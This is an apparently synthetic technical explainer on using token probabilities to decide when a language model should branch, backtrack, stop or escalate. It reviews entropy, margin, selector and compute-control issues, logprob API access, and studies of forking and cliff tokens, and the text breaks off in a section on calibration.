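# Using token probabilities to decide when a language model should branch, backtrack or seek more context

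## Token probabilities and the decisions they can trigger

A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, writes one token at a time, usually a word or part of a word. Before each token, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. These probabilities show how likely the top choice is and how close the second comes. Most applications discard them once the token is chosen, but some researchers use them to steer reasoning. When the probabilities suggest that the model is unsure, their software can try a second continuation, delete the latest lines and have the model rewrite them, use more computation on the next token, look up outside text, or pass the problem to a stronger model.

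The motive for using token probabilities this way is mostly to save computation. A common way to raise accuracy is majority voting, also called self-consistency, which samples many complete solutions to the same problem and returns the most frequent answer. *Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that voting raises the accuracy of the model Qwen3-8B from 68% to 82% on AIME 2025, a set of 30 hard problems from an American school mathematics contest, but uses 511 additional solutions per question and 100 million additional tokens. Much of that text presumably repeats steps that gave the model no trouble the first time. If a few uncertain tokens decide whether a solution succeeds, and if the probabilities can be used to identify them (both are open to doubt), the same gain should take far less computation.

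That hope is hard to test. Besides watching token probabilities, a typical system of this kind generates more text than its baseline and has some way to pick the best of it, so any of the three could explain a higher score.

### From scores to text

At every step the model gives each token *i* in its vocabulary a raw score $z_i$, called a logit. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

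$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here *T* is the temperature, a setting that sharpens the distribution when it is low and flattens it when it is high.

Suppose a model is solving a problem about two trains approaching each other. It has written "to get the closing speed, we", and the main candidates for the next token are "subtract" with a score of 4.00, "add" with 3.96 and "multiply" with 0.78. At *T* = 1 the exponentials are 54.6, 52.5 and 2.2, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.50, 0.48 and 0.02. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it picks "subtract", which is the wrong operation. Sampling, which draws a token at random in proportion to its probability, picks "add" about half the time.

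Whatever the model writes becomes part of its input for the next step. For a prompt *x* and an output *y* of *N* tokens, the probability of the whole output is a product of single steps:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{N} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for everything the model wrote before position *t*. Nothing in this procedure revises an earlier token. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Uncertainty Signals Help?*, stress how badly this suits computer code, where one early slip can leave an entire program unable to run. Prose reasoning is more forgiving, since a model can write "wait, that is wrong" and redo the step. Still, the word "subtract" stays in the text and every later token depends on it. A model that never notices the slip will carry the wrong speed through to the end of its trace, the complete run of written reasoning from question to answer.

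### Measuring confidence at a single token

Sort the probabilities at one position from largest to smallest and call them $p_1$, $p_2$, $p_3$ and so on. The simplest signal is $p_1$ itself, the top-token probability. Next to it stands $p_2$, the second-choice probability. The difference between them is the margin:

$$m = p_1 - p_2$$

A small margin means high contention, that is, a second choice that closely rivals the first. In the train problem the margin is 0.02.

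Token entropy takes in the whole vocabulary:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

The entropy of the next-token distribution is zero when a single token holds all the probability, and it reaches ln *V* when *V* tokens share the probability equally. Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats.

Fu and colleagues use another measure, under the name "token confidence". They average the log-probabilities of the *k* most probable tokens and reverse the sign:

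$$C_k = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \ln p_j$$

Higher values mean more confidence. When one token has nearly all the probability, the other *k* − 1 tokens have tiny probabilities, whose logarithms are large negative numbers, so the negated average is large.

All of these are supposed to measure the same thing, and on easy cases they agree. They part company on quite ordinary distributions:

| Distribution over the next token | $p_1$ | Margin | Entropy (nats) | Negated top-10 average |
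|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.48, 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.78 | (only three tokens) |
| 0.50 and fifty tokens at 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 2.65 | 4.2 |
| Two tokens near 0.50, eight at 0.000001 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.69 | 11.2 |
| 0.90, 0.05 and eight tokens at 0.00625 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 4.4 |

The top two rows have the same top-token probability. By margin, the train problem is a near tie and the fifty-token case a comfortable lead; by entropy, the fifty-token case is more than three times as uncertain. Neither measure is mistaken. Margin registers a duel between two options, and entropy registers how many options are alive. Fifty ways to open a sentence may all lead to the same answer, while "add" and "subtract" don't. Then again, fifty live options can also mean that the model has no idea. (Whether uncertain tokens mark real decisions at all is a separate, empirical matter.)

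A pure two-way tie has an entropy of ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, however important the choice is, so a higher entropy threshold misses every such tie. *TreeAdv* (Cao, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) branches training runs where entropy exceeds 1.4 nats and lowers that threshold towards 1.0 as training proceeds. The train problem, at 0.78 nats, would never trigger a branch.

Top-token probability is also a poor guide to entropy. *Video-HopChain* (Nguyen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) points out that one value of $p_1$ is compatible with many entropies, so gates based on $p_1$ and gates based on entropy will pick different positions. With $p_1$ at 0.50 and a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, entropy can range from 0.69 nats, if one other token holds the remaining half, to 6.65 nats, if all the other tokens share it equally.

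In the last column of the table, the negated top-10 average is 11.2 for the two-way tie and 4.4 for the distribution with a 90% favourite, so the tie counts as much more confident. The formula gives each of the ten tokens equal weight, and eight of the ten are unlikely, so the measure mostly reflects how little probability the model gives to the tail. That may be useful for judging a long stretch of text, and Fu and colleagues use it that way, averaging over whole traces or over windows of a thousand or more tokens. But it can give the wrong signal when used to detect a two-way fork at a single token.

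Wu and colleagues compare several more signals. Negative log-likelihood, or surprisal, is $-\ln p(y_t)$ for the token that the model wrote. It depends on which token happens to be sampled. In the train problem, "subtract" has a surprisal of 0.69 nats and "multiply" 3.91, although both come from the same distribution. Gini impurity is $1 - \sum_i p_i^2$, and it tends to follow entropy (0.52 for the train problem, 0.75 for the fifty-token case). Two further signals need repeated passes through the model with some of its internal connections randomly switched off. Predictive entropy is the entropy of the average distribution over those passes. The variation ratio is $1 - f/N$, where *f* is how often the most frequent token came up in *N* passes. Wu and colleagues use five passes per position, so these two signals take far more compute than those available from ordinary generation.

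To judge a line, a paragraph or a trace, a system also has to summarize its token-level numbers, and the choice of summary matters as much as the choice of formula. Suppose 999 tokens have an entropy of 0.05 nats and one has 2.65. The mean is 0.053, barely different from that of a stretch with no uncertain token, while the maximum is 2.65. Wu and colleagues take the maximum entropy and the mean margin over a program statement. Fu and colleagues object to averages over a whole trace because they can similarly hide local uncertainty, and they also compute the mean over a sliding window of recent tokens, the lowest window mean in the trace, the mean of the lowest tenth of windows, and the mean over the last 2,048 tokens.

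Temperature changes the margin and entropy even when the model's scores stay the same. At *T* = 0.5, the scores from the train problem become probabilities of about 0.52, 0.48 and 0.001. The margin doubles to 0.04, and entropy drops from 0.78 to 0.70. A threshold tuned at one temperature is therefore not valid at another, unless the software always reads the probabilities before it applies the temperature.

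### What a gate can do

A gate is a rule that triggers an extra action when a confidence signal crosses a threshold. The actions differ considerably in how much computation they use. Branching continues the same partial trace in two or more ways, and each extra continuation takes as much computation as the rest of the solution. Backtracking, or rollback, deletes the latest part of the trace and has the model write again from an earlier point, which wastes the deleted tokens but leaves only one solution in progress. Pausing uses more computation on the next token before the model commits to it. Stopping is the only action that can save computation outright, and Fu and colleagues use it to abandon a trace when its recent confidence falls too low. A gate can also trigger retrieval, which fetches outside text and adds it to the prompt, or escalation, which calls a stronger model or a checker.

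Low confidence is the usual trigger, but Nguyen and colleagues use high confidence in their training method. When the first four attempts at a question all succeed or all fail, the next four must avoid the most likely token wherever its probability exceeds 0.95, so that the model explores paths it would otherwise almost never take. In the rollback system of Wu and colleagues, a failed syntax check or test triggers the rollback, not token probabilities. Entropy helps decide where to roll back to, but only when the error message gives no usable location or the same location keeps failing.

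### Why branching needs a selector

Unlike a rollback, which leaves one solution, branching produces two or more, so a selector has to choose among them. The selector may be a vote, a scoring model, a test or the model's own confidence. Whether branching helps or hurts depends on how well the selector chooses.

Take 100 problems on which a gate opens one alternative path. On 30 of them only the first path leads to the right answer, on 20 only the alternative does, and on the remaining 50 both succeed or both fail. A system that always keeps the first path wins the 30. A selector that picks the right path 80% of the time wins 0.8 × 50 = 40 of the contested problems, a gain of 10 points. A coin flip wins 25 of them, a loss of 5 points, and the system has paid for the extra path as well. More generally, if the first path alone is right in a share *a* of cases, the alternative alone in a share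 *b*, and the selector is right in a share *s* of the contested ones, then

$$\text{gain} = s(a+b) - a$$

and branching pays only when *s* exceeds *a*/(*a* + *b*), here 60%. This also shows what a good gate could contribute. If it found positions where the two paths were equally likely to be the right one, say 25 cases each, a coin flip would lose nothing and the 80% selector would gain 15 points.

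A perfect selector would gain 20 points in the original example, and pass@k measures this upper limit. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts is correct, even if no available method could identify the correct one. It can be much higher than the accuracy of the answers a user would receive. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem 20% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time. Pass@1, the accuracy of a single attempt, is 20%. Ten independent attempts include the right answer with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, but a majority vote over many attempts picks the wrong answer.

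Metric labels in this literature should be read with care. Cao and colleagues write that they report Pass@32 on small contests, but their results include 71.98% on a 30-problem exam. Pass@32 is the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts, so with 30 problems it can only change in steps of 3.33 points and cannot equal 71.98%. An average over 32 runs can (691 correct out of 960), so the figure is single-attempt accuracy averaged over repeats, a much stricter measure than Pass@32.

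Majority voting is the cheapest selector. It counts the traces that end in each answer *a*,

$$V(a) = \sum_{t} \mathbf{1}[\text{answer}(t) = a]$$

and returns the answer with the highest count. With two branches that disagree it is useless, since the vote is one to one. Fu and colleagues multiply each vote by the confidence of its trace, which at least breaks ties, although it asks the same probabilities that raised the alarm to settle the matter. Code offers something better, because a program can run against tests. For mathematics, many systems use a process reward model, a separate model trained to score individual reasoning steps. That model brings in whatever it learned from its own training data, and here the accounting gets murky: a system with a gate and a process reward model may owe its whole improvement to the second component.

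### The controls a fair test needs

The most basic control is an equal-compute comparison, which gives the gated method and its baseline the same limit on tokens or computing time. Branching halfway through a 4,000-token trace adds another 2,000 tokens, so a baseline that stops after one trace uses less compute. Over many problems, a fair baseline would get one additional full trace for every two branches, plus a way to choose among the traces. A very early branch uses nearly as many tokens as sampling a second solution from scratch, because the two traces share so little text.

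The size of the gain in Fu and colleagues' headline result depends heavily on the baseline. With OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, their best filtered vote over 512 traces reaches 99.9% on AIME 2025. That is 8.1 points above a single trace (91.8%) but only 2.9 points above an ordinary majority vote over 512 traces (97.0%). The confidence signal therefore adds slightly less than one problem out of 30.

Token counts can also make a method look more efficient than it is, because they leave out repeated passes and the work of a process reward model, which processes many tokens but generates almost none. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison of signals does not equalise compute, since the multi-pass signals need five passes and the others need one.

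Even when compute is equal, better accuracy doesn't show that token probabilities are a good guide to where to act. Testing that requires a comparison with a gate that fires as often as the real one but at random positions. If the random gate does equally well, the benefit came from the extra search, not the confidence signal. Cao and colleagues run a similar control during training, replacing their entropy rule with branching at line and paragraph breaks, and find that accuracy gains level off in the later stages. This is decent evidence that placement matters, but line breaks aren't random positions and may be worse than chance. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of entropy, because the entropy version forbids branching at a list of formatting tokens and allows it only after a break in the text has appeared.

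The remaining control measures how well the same selector performs without the gate. The process reward model, test suite or vote chooses from a set of complete, independently sampled traces that together use the same total compute as the gated method.

Wu and colleagues come close to isolating the effect of token probabilities in one experiment. They run CodeLlama-7B, an older open code model, on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python tasks. Plain decoding solves 23%, and checking the code for failures without any rollback solves 25%. Going back to the reported error and rewriting from there raises the figure to 33%. Adding entropy to choose the rollback point, with the same checks and token budget, raises it to 39%. Token probabilities therefore account for 6 points of the 16-point improvement, or about ten tasks. A comparison with rollback to a randomly chosen earlier statement would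 show whether entropy picks better rollback points than chance.

### Who can read the probabilities

Programmers call these numbers logprobs, short for log-probabilities, and access to them has shrunk in commercial models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the logprobs settings from any request whose reasoning effort is not "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not offer "none", so no permitted setting returns token probabilities from them. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do offer it, but selecting it turns off the extended reasoning that a probability-based gate would steer.

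Even permitted requests have been unreliable. In the developer forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users who tested earlier GPT-5 models with reasoning off usually got the log-probability of the generated token, but requests for two or more top candidates often ended in server errors. Without a second candidate's log-probability, a gate can't compute the margin between candidates.

Google introduced logprobs for Gemini and then dropped them from newer models within about a year. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced logprobs for the Gemini models on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, in July 2025. By August 2026 a developer, J_Kvt, reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* that Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them but the newer models did not. J_Kvt was told that this was intended and that "logprobs are no longer returned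 for 3.X models". *Generate content with the Gemini API* (Google Cloud), a reference that also covers Gemini 4, still lists a setting for the log-probabilities of up to 20 candidates per step, with no model restriction. Because the 3.X models no longer return logprobs, that entry is weak evidence that Gemini 4 does, and a developer would have to send a request to find out.

Anthropic provides a layer that lets software written for OpenAI's interface call its Claude models. A September 2025 version of the documentation marks the logprobs field as ignored. A year later, *OpenAI SDK compatibility* still warned that the layer ignores most unsupported fields without raising an error. A gate carelessly ported to this layer could therefore never receive the token probabilities it needs.

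To branch or roll back, the software must read the token probabilities and also restart the model from an exact point in its partial reasoning. It can't restart the model this way through an interface that hides the reasoning.

Open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters for anyone to run, have neither problem in principle, because whoever runs the model can compute the full distribution and restart from any token. Fu and colleagues and Wu and colleagues experiment on such models. The serving software can still impose a limit. Cao and colleagues ran their model with vLLM, a widely used open-source program, which in their set-up returned probabilities for only the 20 most probable tokens at each step. They computed entropy from those 20 and treated all other tokens as having zero probability. This doesn't change the entropy for the train problem. But for the distribution with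 0.50 on one token and 0.01 on each of fifty others, it reduces the measured entropy from 2.65 nats to 1.22, below their gate's initial threshold of 1.4. The margin stays at 0.49 because it needs only the two largest probabilities.

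## What low-confidence tokens reveal about reasoning errors

A gate based on token probabilities can help only if uncertain tokens affect the answer often enough to justify the extra search, and if errors usually begin at uncertain tokens, since the gate does not trigger elsewhere. Both conditions hold to a degree, though less clearly than early papers suggested.

### High-entropy tokens in written reasoning

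In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured the entropy at each of more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B generated while solving the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems at temperature 1. Just over half the tokens had an entropy below 0.01 nats. The 80th percentile was 0.672 nats, and they call the tokens above it forking tokens. The tokens with the highest average entropy were connecting words such as "wait", "however", "thus" and "suppose", while those with the lowest were word endings, code fragments and pieces of formulas.

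When the choice is between two tokens, the entropy reaches the 0.672-nat cut-off only if the probabilities are split about 60/40 or closer. A 70/30 split, at 0.61 nats, falls short.

Wang, Yu and colleagues tested whether these tokens matter by using one temperature for tokens above the cut-off and another for tokens below it. Lowering the temperature at the forking tokens reduced accuracy much more than lowering it elsewhere. Raising it at the forking tokens worked far better than raising it elsewhere, which could turn the output into nonsense. They conclude that sampling should allow variety at forking tokens.

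Part of this result follows from how temperature changes probabilities, though. If a token has probability 0.99 and a single rival, a temperature of 0.5 raises its probability to 0.9999, so cooling has almost no effect. A temperature of 2 lowers it to 0.91, so the rival appears about one time in eleven, often in the middle of a word or a number. Tokens below the entropy cut-off also outnumber those above it four to one. The experiment shows that a model tolerates variety at high-entropy tokens, but it doesn't establish whether those tokens determine if the answer is right.

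In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several solutions to each problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the tokens of correct solutions more likely. In their training experiment, Wang, Yu and colleagues updated the model using only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy in each batch. The scores below are averages over six mathematics benchmarks.

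| Base model | Trained on all tokens | Trained on top 20% | Change in answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.7 | 54.2 | +37% |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.4 | 64.4 | +61% |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.6 | 70.7 | +24% |

Training the 8B model on the other 80% of tokens did much worse than training on all of them, so most of what the model learns from this kind of feedback seems to come from its high-entropy tokens. But the models trained on those tokens also write longer answers, so some of the gain may come from extra computation at test time. A comparison with a random fifth of the tokens would have made the evidence stronger. Gating is also harder than selecting tokens for training, because a gate has to identify the token in a single trace that is about to lead to a wrong answer. A set of tokens can be useful for training on average even if most of them are harmless.

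### Planning, phrasing and synonyms

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, tried to identify the tokens that steer a solution. They extracted every phrase of three to five words from a large set of correct solutions, grouped phrases with similar meanings, and kept the 20% of groups that appeared in the most solutions. These groups contain phrases like "let's try a different approach". They classified every token inside such a phrase as a planning token and all others as execution tokens.

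Most planning tokens had high entropy (in the top 30%), but fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens served planning. Many of the others may reflect variation in phrasing or calculation that doesn't change the line of reasoning.

High entropy can help locate planning tokens even if they make up a small share of high-entropy tokens. Suppose 4% of all tokens are planning tokens, 60% of those have high entropy, and 30% of all tokens have high entropy. Planning tokens then make up 8% of high-entropy tokens, twice the rate that a random gate would achieve. The definition of planning tokens also counts only stock phrases that recur across many solutions, so it leaves out decisions peculiar to one problem. In the train problem, the choice between "add" and "subtract" would count as execution. The share of high-entropy tokens that matter is therefore probably above 10%, though a gate that fires at all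 of them would still use much of its compute on choices of wording.

Wang, Xu and colleagues also trained models with extra weight on planning tokens. Qwen3-4B-Instruct scored 65.1 on AIME 2025, up from 60.0 under standard training, while Llama-3.1-8B rose only from 0.5 to 0.8. Two research groups reported gains after favouring rather different sets of tokens, so a training gain is weak evidence for either definition of a decisive token.

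Synonyms are the clearest source of false alarms. Pang, Cao and Luo (2025), in *Reasoning Pattern Matters*, give the example of "company" and "company's", which can split the probability even when the choice doesn't affect the reasoning. Entropy and margin depend only on the probabilities, so an even split between "so" and "thus" gives the same values as an even split between "add" and "subtract".

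### Replacing a token and resampling

A more direct test is to change the token and see what happens to the answer. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, start from one trace. At each position they take the tokens that the model might plausibly have written instead, put each in place, and have the model complete the text many times. Write $o_{t,w}$ for the distribution of final answers after token *w* at position *t*. Weighting by the probability of each token gives the outlook at that position:

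$$o_t = \sum_w p(w \mid x_{<t})\, o_{t,w}$$

If $o_{t,w}$ differs sharply between two likely tokens, the position is a real fork. Suppose 90% of continuations after "add" reach the right closing speed, compared with 15% after "subtract". Choosing "add" over "subtract" then raises the success rate by 75 percentage points. If the choice were between "so" and "thus", the two rates would be nearly equal, even if both words were equally likely.

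Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on seven tasks and found many forks, or tokens at which the probabilities of the final answers shift sharply. In one question about an actress, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely until the 34th token, where nearly all the probability shifted to a wrong answer, Mia Sara. Some forks occurred unexpectedly at punctuation marks and spaces.

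The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), on a small Microsoft model, applies the same idea to correctness. A pivotal token is one that sharply changes the probability of eventually reaching the right answer. In the report's main example, GPT-4o works on a math problem that it solves 31% of the time, and the researchers sampled 529 completions after every token. The token "negative" made success likely, although its probability was 0.31, against 0.66 for "product". A later token, "(a)", which had a probability of 0.12 against 0.88 for "(b)", made success less likely again. Many other tokens had low probabilities and made no difference.

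Those probabilities give an entropy of at least 0.7 nats at "negative" and probably about 0.37 at "(a)". An entropy gate with a cut-off of 0.672 would have opened at "negative", the lucky choice, and stayed shut at "(a)", the harmful one.

Sampling hundreds of completions after every token takes a lot of compute, so the Phi-4 researchers use a form of binary search. They compare the success probability before and after a stretch of text. If it changes by more than a set amount, they split the stretch in two and repeat until single tokens remain. This can miss a rise and a fall that cancel out within one stretch. They also restrict the search to questions the model answers correctly 20% to 80% of the time, because pivotal tokens are rare in very easy or very hard ones. Many of the tokens they found were not mistakes. In one example, multiplying both sides of an equation by each denominator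 in turn is as valid as cross-multiplying, but the model is more likely to solve the problem after cross-multiplying.

Pang and colleagues reduce the computation differently, with a procedure they call rollout-based forking token detection. It takes the positions with the highest entropy, substitutes the most probable alternatives at each, and generates several continuations. It keeps a position if, for some alternative, a large enough share of the continuations end in a different answer. When the task is to decide whether two figures in a company report refer to the same fact, this separates a choice between "2024" and "2023" from a choice between synonyms. Because the search starts from high-entropy positions, it can discard false alarms but misses any decisive token that the model wrote with confidence. The procedure also doesn't resample after the original token, so if the model would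 have changed its answer 40% of the time anyway, those changes are wrongly attributed to the substitute.

### How much of the sensitivity is noise

Resampling estimates are noisy because they use a finite number of continuations. Suppose the true chance of a given answer is 50% at two neighbouring positions, so the token between them has no effect. With 20 continuations at each position, the two estimates will differ by 20 points or more about 27% of the time. With 200 at each, a gap that large appears less than once in 10,000 comparisons.

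*Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) generated 1.77 billion tokens from two 8B models on 100 multiple-choice questions. It resampled one model at every token and the other, which writes much longer reasoning, at every sentence. As the number of continuations grew, the differences between repeated estimates shrank almost exactly as the square-root law of random sampling predicts, so most of the variation along a trace came from sampling rather than sensitivity to each word. Apart from this noise, the estimates stayed nearly flat for long stretches, with a few abrupt jumps between them.

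Many of the small forks disappear while the sharp ones remain, so the forks a good gate should detect are rarer than earlier plots suggested, and they are easy to miss. With 30 continuations per position, checking every 16 tokens instead of every 4 more than doubled the error near forks (from 0.067 to 0.159, on a scale where 1 means complete disagreement), and the method effectively missed them at still wider spacings. The questions were multiple-choice and the continuations were at most 1,536 tokens long, so the pattern may differ in the much longer traces of current reasoning models.

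### Failures that begin at confident tokens

Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Cliff Tokens*, come closest to measuring how many errors a gate could catch. They estimate the probability of success with 64 continuations at every token of a trace, and flag a token as a cliff if the drop is too large to be noise:

$$\hat p_{t-1} - \hat p_t > 0.1 + 1.645 \cdot SE_t$$

Here $SE_t$ is the standard error of the difference between the two estimates. In one trace the estimate fell from 0.69 to 0.34. The standard error was about 0.08, so the required drop was 0.24, and the actual drop of 0.35 exceeded it. The study covered seven models of up to 8B parameters, with 230 mathematics problems per model, and took 4,047 hours on A100 chips. The method takes too much computation to use as a gate, but it is a good way to evaluate one.

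Removing the first cliff token and sampling again makes a correct answer much more likely. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM1K, a set of grade-school problems, a single new attempt succeeded 60% of the time from just before the token and 23% of the time from just after it. These attempts were separate from the ones used to identify the cliff, so selection doesn't explain the difference. However, 32.4% of the traces with at least one cliff still reached the right answer, and in the worked example the arithmetic slip came at a different token.

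Ko and colleagues then sort cliffs by the model's confidence. They call a token near-certain if it was the top choice and the entropy was below 0.056 nats, the lowest entropy possible when the top token has a probability of 0.99. Each cell below gives the share of cliffs, followed by the share of all tokens.

| Model | Near-certain top choice | Less certain top choice | Lower-ranked token |
|---|---|---|---|
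| Qwen3-0.6B | 29.8% / 64.3% | 41.9% / 32.2% | 28.2% / 3.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.9% / 69.1% | 34.4% / 27.8% | 17.7% / 3.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.0% / 74.3% | 28.8% / 22.0% | 62.2% / 3.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.0% / 66.8% | 25.2% / 28.3% | 52.8% / 4.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 45.2% / 77.6% | 29.8% / 19.7% | 21.4% / 2.7% |

Near-certain tokens trigger fewer failures than expected from how common they are, so entropy is informative. But for Qwen3-8B, these tokens account for almost half of all cliffs. Even a very sensitive entropy gate, set at 0.056 nats, would open at 31% of that model's tokens and still miss those cliffs. A gate at 0.672 nats would miss more.

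Most of the excess risk lies in the last column, where random sampling picked a token other than the most probable one. Across the seven models, such tokens are six to seventeen times as common among cliffs as in ordinary text. Less certain top-ranked tokens are at most about one and a half times as common among cliffs, and slightly less common for Llama-3.1-8B. Checking whether the sampled token was the most probable one may therefore give a better warning than entropy, at least at the sampling temperatures used here.

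The share of near-certain cliffs increases with model size in both the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families. If this trend continues beyond 8B parameters, which none of these studies tested, gates will miss a growing share of errors as models improve.

### Averaging over a window and excluding tokens

Developers have two common repairs for false alarms. One is to average entropy over the last *w* tokens:

$$\bar H_t = \frac{1}{w}\sum_{i=t-w+1}^{t} H_i$$

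Over a window of ten tokens, an even choice between two synonyms gives an average of 0.07 nats if the other nine tokens are near-certain, while ten tokens at 0.4 nats each give an average of 0.4. A threshold of 0.3 therefore filters out the synonyms and catches the longer stretch of uncertainty. Unfortunately, it also misses the choice between "add" and "subtract", which would raise the average to only 0.08. Averaging detects uncertain passages rather than single uncertain choices. The model has usually written several more tokens by the time the average rises, so the measure suits stopping or rolling back better than branching at the exact point of choice.

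The other repair is a list of tokens at which the software may not branch, such as the formatting tokens that Cao and colleagues exclude. This takes little compute and surely removes many pointless branches, but it would also remove the forks that Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues found at spaces and punctuation. Adding connecting words to the list would be worse, since Wang, Yu and colleagues regard "however" and "suppose" as among the real forks. The same word can change the argument in one sentence and be filler in another. Resampling can distinguish these uses, but checking ten positions with three alternatives and eight continuations each would take 240 extra continuations for one trace.

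### Committed failure and persistent uncertainty

Single tokens may be the wrong unit for detecting reasoning errors. In *How Language Models Fail*, Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026) ask how well, and how early, the token probabilities over a whole stretch of reasoning predict a wrong final answer. They propose two forms of failure. In a committed failure, the model settles on a wrong approach early, and later uncertainty has little to do with the outcome. In persistent uncertainty, the model never settles on an approach, and evidence of the failure accumulates until the end.

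They generated one trace per question at temperature 0.6. At each token they computed the entropy, the margin, the negative logarithm of $p_1$, the number of tokens needed to cover 90% of the probability, and the share of top candidates with at least 90% of the most likely token's probability. They took the mean and maximum of each signal over the first 128, 256, 400, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens and over the full trace. For each window, a logistic regression (a simple statistical classifier) used these ten numbers to predict failure on questions outside its training data.

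The score is the area under the precision–recall curve, or PR-AUC. Precision is the share of flagged traces that really fail, recall is the share of failing traces that the classifier flags, and the area summarizes the trade-off between them over all thresholds. A perfect classifier scores 1, and random guessing scores the failure rate, so 0.4 is far better than guessing if 5% of traces fail but no better if 40% do. Thoria and colleagues class failures as committed when the score peaks at an early window and then falls, and they call the peak the commitment point. They class failures as persistent when the score keeps rising to the end.

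The final analysis includes eight models, from Qwen3.5-2B to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and four benchmarks: GSM8K (grade-school mathematics), MATH-500 (competition mathematics), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and LiveCodeBench (programming). That yields 20 usable pairs of model and benchmark, and splitting one pair by difficulty brings the total to 23 cases. Fourteen cases count as committed and nine as persistent.

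| Model and benchmark | Class | Best early window | PR-AUC there | PR-AUC, full trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, LiveCodeBench | Committed | 256 tokens | 0.430 | 0.374 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, MATH-500 | Committed | 256 tokens | 0.186 | 0.126 |
| GPT-4o, GPQA Diamond | Committed | 1,024 tokens | 0.640 | 0.635 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | Persistent | 2,048 tokens | 0.816 | 0.821 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, GSM8K | Persistent | 2,048 tokens | 0.176 | 0.191 |

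Among the undivided pairs, the early window has a statistically clear advantage only in the first two rows. When all committed cases are pooled, the advantage is 0.013 (95% interval 0.005 to 0.020).

Thoria and colleagues count a case as committed only if it shows an early advantage, so the result they stress, that all 14 committed cases show one, follows from the definition. Choosing the best of several windows also inflates the difference. They leave out pairs with very high or very low failure rates when the classifier barely beats chance, so the study can't show how often the signals work in general.

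The commitment is also an inference, because nobody resampled from the supposed commitment point to see whether the answer was already fixed. An average over 256 tokens may predict better than an average over 2,000 only because routine text dilutes the longer one. The classification is still a useful warning for gate design, since the same signal can be most informative at different stages for different models and tasks.

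On GPQA Diamond, disagreement among 15 samples predicted failure with a PR-AUC of about 0.78, against about 0.42 for token probabilities from a single trace. Disagreement would be expected to miss errors a model has committed to, since the model would repeat the same wrong answer in every sample, but the three models tested included one with such failures. Combining the two signals added between 0.026 and 0.045, with intervals that include zero. Token probabilities did better at identifying questions that need no majority vote. For Gemma 4 31B, skipping the vote on the 30% of questions with the most confident traces missed none of the 20 cases in which the vote was wrong. For Qwen3.5-9B, whose failures were persistent, skipping 20% missed none of 24, and skipping 30% missed two.

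### Why a confident error never opens a gate

When a model puts a probability of 0.99 on a wrong token, the margin is at least 0.98. Entropy has a ceiling as well. For a vocabulary of *V* tokens,

$$H \le -p_1 \ln p_1 - (1-p_1)\ln(1-p_1) + (1-p_1)\ln(V-1)$$

and with 150,000 tokens this comes to 0.175 nats. That is far below the 0.672 of Wang, Yu and colleagues and the 1.0 to 1.4 of Cao and colleagues. No choice of formula helps, because a correct token with the same probabilities would produce the same reading.

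Sampling more often from the same point doesn't help much either. If the model reaches that position 64 times, there is a 53% chance that it writes the wrong token every time. A gate that uses high confidence as a reason to stop would end the reasoning on a wrong answer.

The underlying problem is that token probabilities are not guaranteed to be calibrated. A model is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers to which it assigns 80% confidence are right. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) points out that token probabilities measure how likely the text is, not how likely it is to be correct, and that rewarding correct answers in training does not by itself produce calibration. Confidence that a model states in words has similar problems. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to describe their own behaviour accurately, cites evidence that models are often overconfident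 and that reinforcement learning can make this worse.

One remedy is to train a model to predict its own accuracy. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open-weight models to do this on multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and arithmetic. Before answering, each model had to estimate the probability it would assign to the correct option. Before training, the models' stated estimates had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.04). After training, with a small added component that read the estimate from the model's internal state, the correlation averaged 0.73 on held-out topics.

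Much of that improvement came from a substitute for accuracy. The researchers also measured output consistency, which for a question with *M* options is

$$C = 1 - \frac{H}{\ln M}$$

where *H* is the entropy over the options. It is 0 when the model spreads its probability evenly and 1 when it always picks the same option, right or wrong. A model that gives 0.97 to one wrong option out of four and 0.01 to each of the others has a consistency of 0.88 and an accuracy of 0.01.

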